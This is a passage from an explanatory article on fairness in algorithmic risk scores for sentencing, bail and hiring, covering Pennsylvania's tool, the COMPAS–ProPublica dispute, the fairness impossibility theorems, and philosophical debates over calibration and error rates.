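# Algorithms in Criminal Sentencing and Job Screening Where People Disagree About What a Good Decision Is

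## How a prediction becomes a decision, and where moral choices enter

Courts, prisons and employers use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, how to sentence and whom to hire. In criminal justice, the models usually produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime within three years. In hiring, they usually produce an applicant score, a number or rank that estimates how well a person would do a job or how closely the person fits what the employer asked for. A judge or recruiter normally makes the final decision and can override the system's recommendation. People disagree about whether these systems predict well, but they also disagree about what a good decision would be, which better prediction does not settle.

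Most court tools are simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded that most instruments in use rest on classical statistics. They could identify only one working machine-learning system, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. Even COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the field's best-known dispute, seems to work roughly as a weighted sum. The nine factors in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a tool for bail hearings, all concern age, the current charge or the person's record. As an example of how factors are weighted, the general scale on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male Risk Item Scoring* form gives a man 35 points for being under 26, none for being over 60, and 40 for the longest criminal history.

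### From past records to a decision

Pennsylvania's sentencing score has been in effect since July 1, 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page. To build it, the commission examined what happened over three years to 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It used regression, a method that estimates how much each fact about a person adds to the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay fixed. The score uses seven facts: age, gender, the number of prior convictions, their type, the type of the current offense, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. Each is worth points, such as one for being male, up to a total of 18.

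The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* classify people with fewer than 5 points as low risk and people with 12 or more as high risk. About 18% of people are classified as low risk, 4% as high risk and the rest as "typical". The software prints "Additional Information Recommended" on the sentencing form for both low-risk and high-risk people, but doesn't show which category they are in. The judge may then order a fuller report on the person before passing sentence.

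An employer can score job applicants in the same way. Suppose a retailer has kept the application forms of everyone it hired over ten years and the yearly ratings their managers gave them. A developer fits a model that predicts the ratings from the forms, the software scores each new applicant, and a recruiter invites the top twenty to interview. A language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, requires fewer steps. The employer gives it a job description and a résumé and asks for a rating from 1 to 10, without having to collect its own records. The rating still draws on the past through the text used to train the model, and the closest thing to a stated aim is the wording of the request.

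### What to predict, and from what

Someone has to choose the target, which is the outcome the system predicts. A 2018 draft by the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing defined recidivism as any rearrest within three years or a return to prison for a technical violation (a breach of the conditions of release). The adopted version counts a rearrest only if it ends in a conviction. A parolee who went back to prison for breaking a curfew was a recidivist under the first definition but is not one under the second, and no data set could show which definition is right.

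People care about crime, but the records contain arrests and convictions. These are proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for the one of interest. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that white and Black people who commit the same offense often face arrest and conviction at different rates, especially for minor drug crimes, so a model fitted to those records can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Developers often respond by predicting only violent crime, where researchers believe the records are more even, but violent crime is hard to predict because it is rare. Pennsylvania's commission built a separate scale for crimes against a person, but slightly less than 5% of people went on to commit such a crime, and the scale produced too many false alarms. The commission dropped it and was left with the broader target. In the retailer's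 case, the proxy is the managers' ratings, which reflect whatever the managers happened to like.

Designers also choose which inputs to permit. Pennsylvania excludes race and also county, which many commentators thought would stand in for race, but it keeps gender. The commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives the reasons. In its data, 35% of the men and 26% of the women reoffended. When staff tried the tool without gender, the share of women rated high risk rose from 7.9% to 14.0% at the cut-off then under discussion. Accuracy for women fell, and nothing changed for men. This is a good argument for keeping gender if accuracy is the test, but a critic can accept all these figures and still object to a court adding a point to a man's score because he is a man.

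### Counting the errors

The table below scales the commission's published count for 45,852 offenders down to 100 people. It splits the risk scale near the middle, so half of them are classified as high risk. The cut-off that Pennsylvania adopted classifies far fewer people as high risk.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 26 (true positives) | 24 (false positives) | 50 |
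| Rated low risk | 8 (false negatives) | 42 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here 34 in 100. The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among those who did not reoffend, here 24 of 66, or 36%. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among those who did reoffend, here 8 of 34, or 24%.

A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool for the commission. They read along the top row, saw that about 48% of the high-risk ratings were wrong, and advised the commission to use only the low-risk ratings. The commission replied by reading down the columns, which showed that the tool had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as high risk and 64% of the others as low risk. Both sides had the arithmetic right, but the students cared about how far a judge can trust a high-risk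 rating, while the commission also wanted to count the reoffenders the tool had caught.

Comparing fairness between groups requires one such table per group. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same observed rate of reoffending in every group. Predictive parity means that people rated high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. Equal error rates, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group.

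A system can have one of these properties without another. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) describe a hypothetical parole tool with false positive and false negative rates of 40% for both women and men. In their example, half of the women and two-thirds of the men failed on parole. Because of that difference alone, predictions of failure were right 60% of the time for women and 75% of the time for men, so the tool had equal error rates but not predictive parity. Somebody has to decide which property to require and which groups to compare, such as men and women, rich and poor defendants, or young and old defendants.

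All these numbers also depend on outcomes that are known only for people who were released or hired. A court never finds out what a detained person would have done if released, and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it turned away. This is called the selective labels problem. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls it the strongest objection to a study of bail tools built on such data, but argues that the error has a likely direction. Judges tend to detain the people who look most dangerous, so those released are probably safer than defendants in general. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the error is.

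### Where to draw the line

A probability decides nothing until someone sets a threshold, the score above which a court treats a person as high risk or an employer thinks an applicant worth interviewing. There is a standard way to derive one. Let p be the probability that a defendant will offend if released. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, detaining someone who would have done no harm, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, releasing someone who then offends. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Detention is the cheaper choice when

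(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives a threshold of about 0.33 when missed offenses are twice as bad as false alarms. MIT Technology Review took its inspiration from William Blackstone, the English judge who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that the second error is ten times as bad as the first, which may not be what he meant, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91.

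Pennsylvania's commission tried to avoid this kind of weighing. It first placed its cut-offs one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above and below the average score, and defended the method as a way around the "political/unsystematic process" of trading false positives against false negatives. It later raised the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12 to make the ratings more accurate, which cut the high-risk group from roughly 16% of offenders to under 5%. But any threshold, even one set by a statistical convention, implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A probability threshold of 0.2, for instance, makes sense only if a missed offense is four times as bad as a false alarm. In Pennsylvania a false alarm leads to a longer report, so a low threshold is easier to defend there than it would be if a false alarm led to jail.

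Bail is the harder case. According to Pollanen, between 2% and 5% of released defendants in most US jurisdictions are arrested for a violent felony before trial, and at those rates a flag for violence is right in a projected 8% to 17% of cases. At a base rate of 3%, the projection is 11%, so detaining people because of the flag is justified under the rule only if a missed violent offense is at least eight times as bad as a needless detention.

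In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as being the victim of an aggravated assault. If those two harms are equal, the rule above gives a threshold of 0.5.

That figure depends on a further choice, which is to count no harm when the person jailed really would have offended. Corbett-Davies and Goel's version for bail counts the harm of detention for everyone detained. The threshold then becomes the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. For a month in jail and an aggravated assault, the threshold is 1, so detention would be justified only if the person were certain to commit the assault. Stevenson and Mayson think the law requires counting the detainee's suffering in full, since the state may not punish people before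 trial. They also admit that the urge to discount it is strong, and that refusing to do so seems unjust in some cases.

Some considerations are hard to include in any such sum. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) derives an equivalent formula and treats it as the most austere way to model the choice. Needless detention arguably violates a person's rights, and philosophers disagree about whether a rights violation can be added to a calculation like any other harm. Needless detention also harms the person's family and neighbors.

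In hiring, unlike in sentencing, a positive is usually a promising applicant, so a person wrongly turned away is a false negative. An employer with time for twenty interviews may set the threshold so that twenty applicants pass. The employer bears the loss from a bad hire, but the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong rejection, and the employer's accounts need not reflect that harm.

### Whether a forecast should count at all

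Some people would keep prediction out of sentencing however accurate it became, because they think a sentence should depend on what the person did and deserves for it. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but nobody deserves a longer sentence for being 22. Others think a sentence exists to prevent crime, and that a judge who ignores good evidence about the future leaves some victims unprotected and keeps some harmless people in prison. Pennsylvania compromises between these views. Its guidelines, which the commission describes as based on retribution, set a range of sentences, and information about risk and needs helps the court choose within the range. Under the Code, the risk score is not meant to be used to increase punishment. Detention before trial can't be justified as deserved punishment, because the court has not convicted anyone yet, so the forecast of danger has to justify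 it alone.

The parallel dispute in hiring is between merit and equal opportunity. If a job should go to whoever will do it best, an accurate applicant score is close to fair. If people should also have had a fair chance to become good candidates, an accurate score may just pass along the effects of unequal schooling. US law partly addresses both concerns. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Auditors often measure the difference between groups with an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), as Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement for promotion that shut out most Black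 employees and had little to do with the work.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence can settle them. Pennsylvania's staff wanted to know whether dropping gender would hurt women, and they found out by analyzing the data. Selective labels and uneven arrests are harder to resolve, because more records of the same kind would have the same gap. They still raise questions of fact, though, since there is a true number of unrecorded crimes, even if nobody knows it.

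People can agree on a prediction and still disagree about the standard for acting on it. Two judges might read the same file and both put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 60%. One thinks wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, so his threshold for detention is 50% and he detains the defendant. The other thinks wrongful detention is four times as bad, so her threshold is 80% and she releases him. Neither has made a mistake about the defendant, and more case files would not resolve their disagreement if the estimate stayed near 60%.

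More data could make the judges' disagreement matter less often. Both would detain the defendant if the estimate rose to 95% and release him if it fell to 5%, so an accurate enough predictor would leave few cases between their two thresholds. Current tools are far less accurate than that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail instruments that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who thinks it wrong to sentence people for crimes they have not committed would object even if the tool were perfect.

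## The COMPAS dispute in Broward County, Florida

The best-known argument about fair risk scores concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now named equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on a different risk tool, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and is used to predict general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court, and to plan treatment. Defendants answer 137 questions, such as whether a parent has ever gone to jail and how many of their friends use illegal drugs. The software returns scores from 1 to 10, and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The formula is a trade secret, which became the issue in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis.

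Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used COMPAS scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. But Northpointe developed the two reoffending scales for people already under supervision, such as probationers, as Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp point out in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failure, and Broward ran all three on people awaiting trial. Nobody knows exactly how much weight the county's judges gave to the results.

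### ProPublica's study

In *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. They opened with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in.

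ProPublica's reporters describe their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these to court and jail records by name and date of birth, as researchers at Florida State University had done in a 2010 study of the county's scores, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

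The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years of the score. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. They had enough follow-up data for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

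| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| Did not reoffend, among those rated low | 65% | 71% |

News coverage focused on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending. The scale for violent crime did worse. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offense, and its false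 positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

### The replies

Northpointe defended the tool with the measure in the fourth row. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the charge of racial bias and argued that COMPAS had both predictive parity and "accuracy equity", meaning about equal accuracy for each group. ProPublica's own counts support this. Of the people rated medium or high, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, and across all ratings, 64% were correct for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Northpointe also complained that one of the reporters' models made the tool look less accurate than it was. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters agreed that this model showed lower accuracy, but said this was because it included people with less than two years of follow-up.

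Flores and colleagues, three criminal justice researchers, were harsher, although they said they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. They borrowed a standard from educational testing that amounts to calibration. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants, they found rearrest rates of 35% for Black and 29% for white defendants with low scores, 56% and 53% with medium scores, and 75% and 73% with high scores. Adding race to a model that already included the COMPAS score, age and gender did not significantly improve its predictions. These results are good evidence of approximate calibration, and the small differences suggest that, if anything, the scores were slightly too low for Black defendants. COMPAS also ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups (0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants, where 0.5 is guessing).

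COMPAS did fail this test for gender. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

Some of the other objections by Flores and colleagues are weaker. They complained that the reporters had tested the scales on people awaiting trial, for whom Northpointe had not designed them. But Broward was using the scales on those people, so this is a stronger criticism of the county than of the study. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. The gap in false positive rates was smaller in percentage points, but Black defendants who did not reoffend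 were nearly three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high risk.

### Why both sets of numbers can be right

As in the Pennsylvania dispute, the two sides divided by different totals. ProPublica divided by the number of people who did not reoffend, and Northpointe by the number COMPAS had flagged. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a single equation relates the resulting rates.

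Let p be the base rate of reoffending in a group of N people, and let FPR and FNR be the group's false positive and false negative rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in every group.

In this group, Np people reoffend and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. Another N(1 − p) people do not reoffend and the tool flags a share FPR of them, which makes N(1 − p) × FPR false alarms. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false alarms to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

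N(1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × Np(1 − FNR)

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in every group, so 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 40% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend and the tool catches 300 of them. For 60% of its flags to be right, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, which is an FPR of 40%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, it catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, which is an FPR of about 17%.

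Black and white defendants in Broward had base rates of 51% and 39%, so COMPAS could not have roughly equal PPVs for the two groups and also equal error rates. Putting a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.37 into the identity for both groups gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. The actual false positive rates were 45% and 23%, and the false negative rates also differed. Both gaps arose because Black defendants tended to have higher scores and the same cut-off applied to everyone. Gaps of other sizes would also have been consistent with the same base rates and PPVs.

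Chouldechova describes two options. A designer can keep the PPVs equal and equalize just one of the error rates, but the other error rate may then rise sharply. Bringing the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white level would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. A designer can also let the PPVs differ and equalize both error rates, for instance with a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases, though a court might well see it as disparate treatment. It may also lead to more crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the Broward data to show that the trade-off between public safety and the usual measures of fairness can be large.

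An unavoidable gap can still be harmful. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is a year and the minimum is nothing, the average sentence in years for people who would not reoffend equals their false positive rate. With Broward's rates, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants.

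Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that needs no cut-off. They treat scores as probabilities and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in every group.
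- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in every group.

They showed that a scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

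x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups have different base rates but the same average score among people who will not reoffend (x) and among people who will (y), the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, a method can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though that score would be no use to a judge.

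Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can be approximately met only in cases close to one of the two exceptions, so relaxing them slightly does not help much. Their proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's own estimates as well as to software. People still disagree about which property should be given up, and neither theorem settles that question.

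### Problems with the data

Both theorems take the base rates as given, and the Broward base rates came from arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people the study counted as not reoffending probably did commit new crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%. White defendants would then commit new crimes at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same score, and the calibration that Flores and colleagues found would hold for arrests but not for crime.

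The Broward data also had a simpler fault, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept people scored after that date only if they reoffended. This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

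Correcting the mistake lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The share of people rated medium or high who reoffended falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction does more to weaken the case for relying on the tool, because it shows that nearly half of the people rated medium or high had no new arrest within two years. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues used the same files without noticing the error, so their reoffending rates were also too high.

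Most of the argument has been about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined Hispanic defendants with COMPAS scores and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

Newer data from outside Broward show a similar pattern. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models, none of them COMPAS, on records from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, to see whether gaps between Black and white people could be due to chance. Joshi split the records into 250 parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the rest. In all four models, the false positive rate was higher for Black people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. In three of them, the false negative rate was higher for white people, by about 2 to 3 points. But among people predicted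 to reoffend, the share who did differed by less than 2 points between the groups.

Nearly all of these differences were statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty. Any two of the 250 training sets share almost all their records, so the 250 results are not independent. The sizes of the differences are more informative, and they fit what Chouldechova's identity predicts for groups with different base rates.

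### Age

COMPAS does not ask about race, so the gap in false positives must come from other factors, and age is a large part of it. ProPublica found that age predicted a higher score better than any other factor it examined. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 6.4 times as likely to get one for violence. In the two thefts that opened the original article, the woman was 18 and the man was 41.

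A model that uses only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Such a model can produce a racial gap in false positives only if the Black defendants who did not reoffend were younger, on the whole, than the white defendants who did not. This makes it harder to infer from unequal error rates that a formula is itself racially biased, though it does not help a young Black defendant whom the tool has wrongly flagged.

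ProPublica's figure of 45% is also somewhat doubtful because the reporters adjusted for age in only three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). If scores fall steeply with age within a band, part of the effect of age will look like an effect of race. Chouldechova instead entered age as a number, along with gender, prior record and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, down from 2.6 times with no adjustment. But this method assumes that the effect of age follows a straight line, and it does not appear to in the Florida data. Because the formula is secret, it is hard to say how much of the difference would remain after a better adjustment.

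### Comparisons with lay people and judges

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS was worth using. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and the number of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

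Dressel and Farid contrasted the two facts in their formula with the 137 in COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this highly misleading, because most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair and makes the main result less surprising, but it doesn't refute it. If the risk score uses only a short list of facts, a formula with two of the best ones should come close to its accuracy.

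Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They also tested some participants without feedback, because judges rarely find out quickly whether they were right, and asked some to predict violent crime, which had a base rate of 11% in the Broward sample. On that task, people with feedback were right 83% of the time. People without feedback were right only 60% of the time, because they kept overestimating the risk even after the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than a forecast that nobody would commit a violent crime.

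A better test is how well people and tools rank defendants. Lin and colleagues used records from another state, where the risk tool was a questionnaire called the LSI-R, and gave participants ten more facts about each defendant, such as their work and drug use. The half of defendants that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, while a random half would include 50%. The half that the LSI-R rated riskiest included 74%, and a new statistical model reached 80%. So lay people can match a tool when they have a few well-chosen facts and constant feedback, but courtrooms don't provide either of these.

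These participants were not judges, the people COMPAS would assist or replace. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 21 magistrates who handled more than 22,000 bail hearings in and around Houston, Texas. After the researchers set aside cases that no good rule explained, simple rules based on facts such as age and previous warrants could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the magistrates. The rules differed between magistrates. A magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

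## Which measure of fairness should count

A risk score usually can't have both calibration and equal error rates, so someone has to decide which to give up. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky complain that policy documents on AI offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness. Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to offer more guidance. Some defend one measure over the others, some think all the measures assess the wrong thing, and some would stop using forecasts to make decisions about people.

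### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examined eleven proposed measures of fairness by describing an obviously fair prediction and checking which measures it fails.

Each person in his example gets a weighted coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could do as well, and this one does not use information about which room a person is in.

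Hedden imagines two rooms of 20 people each. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. In this example, the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Got heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
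| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Got heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The method passes only one of the eleven measures, calibration, because a coin labeled 0.75 lands heads 75% of the time in either room. The impossibility theorems can't explain the ten failures, since the two rooms have the same base rate. The failures occur because the labels in room B are all close to 0.5, which makes them less informative than the more widely spread labels in room A. Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness, although failing one may still be evidence of unfairness.

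One example is enough to prove this, provided that the method really is fair. That is a moral judgment, and it is easy to make about coins but harder to make about people. Hedden admits that race, unlike a room, affects both how people behave and what their records contain. *People are not coins* (2022) adds that the label describes a person's own coin, while a tool like COMPAS estimates a person's risk from what other, similar people did. A summary of that paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concludes that the measures Hedden rejects might still be necessary for some widely used systems. The difference is real, but it doesn't show which measure those systems should meet. Hedden also has a partial answer. If real defendants with perfectly calibrated risk scores were sent at random to two rooms, the error rates in the two rooms might still differ, but nobody would have been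 wronged because of the room they were in.

Hedden's positive case for calibration is that if a score of 7 goes with a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge who reads every 7 the same way is in effect treating the groups differently. People often say that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects that idea because each person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for race need not be calibrated for gender, age or combinations of these, such as young Black women. In Broward County, COMPAS was roughly calibrated for race but not for gender, since a high score meant a lower risk for women than for men. A Black woman's high score therefore suggests one risk if a judge thinks of her as Black and a lower one if he thinks of her as a woman.

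Calibration is also easy to achieve in an unfair way. If a tool gave every Black defendant in Broward a risk of 43% and every white defendant a risk of 30%, the corrected base rates for the two groups, it would be perfectly calibrated by race even though it used only race. A court that required only calibration would therefore have very little protection against unfair tools. This is consistent with Hedden, who says only that calibration is necessary for fairness.

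More recent work treats calibration as a matter of degree. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) subtracts one group's rate of the outcome from the other's at each score. In the COMPAS figures from Flores and colleagues, that difference was 6 percentage points for low scores and 2 for high scores. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a lack of calibration is unfair in some settings and not in others, so an example like the coins can't settle whether it is unfair in court.

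### Whose complaint is it?

Robert Long, also a philosopher, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Hedden in *Fairness in machine learning*, but he starts from the complaint that a wronged person could make. A teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section one in five of those Bs should have been an A. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

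Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote one of those four papers. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody in it has a complaint of unfair treatment. Long then changes the example so that the teacher grades section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, a quarter of which are mistakes. Section 1 still has the lower error rate, at 15%, but now Filbert is better off in section 2.

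The argument depends on what stays the same when we imagine moving Filbert. If his paper stays the same, the section makes no difference. But if we keep only the fact that he wrote a paper deserving an A, moving him to section 1 cuts his chance of a wrong B from 40% to 10%, because the A papers there are easier to recognize.

Several writers defend a comparison of this second kind. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) show that under certain conditions equal error rates amount to freedom from envy, which roughly means that nobody would prefer the treatment another group gets. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. For a court, those features depend on what justifies detention. If the justification is the crime a person would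 actually commit, everyone who would commit none should face the same chance of detention, so false positive rates should be equal across groups. If it is the risk that the evidence supports, people with the same risk should get the same treatment, even if error rates differ between groups. People who disagree about which justification is right could still accept every number in the Broward data, because their disagreement is moral.

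Long takes the second view, because judges have only the evidence and don't know which defendants are harmless. If a court did know, and for some reason had to detain a few of the harmless ones, he thinks it should choose them by a fair lottery, which would equalize false positive rates.

He also points out that equal error rates can hurt the people they are supposed to help. Suppose a county gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. Black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest, so equalizing false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for them, and some would go without money that white defendants with the same risk received. This is a good objection to equal error rates as a general rule. Someone could still favor equal error rates only where a positive rating hurts people and the group with more false positives is already disadvantaged,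 but that argument depends heavily on the existing disadvantage.

### Error rates as a warning

The legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the rival measures serve different purposes. Calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness is usually about how to treat people, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. ProPublica's error rates for COMPAS give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though someone had decided that a false positive matters less when the defendant is Black.

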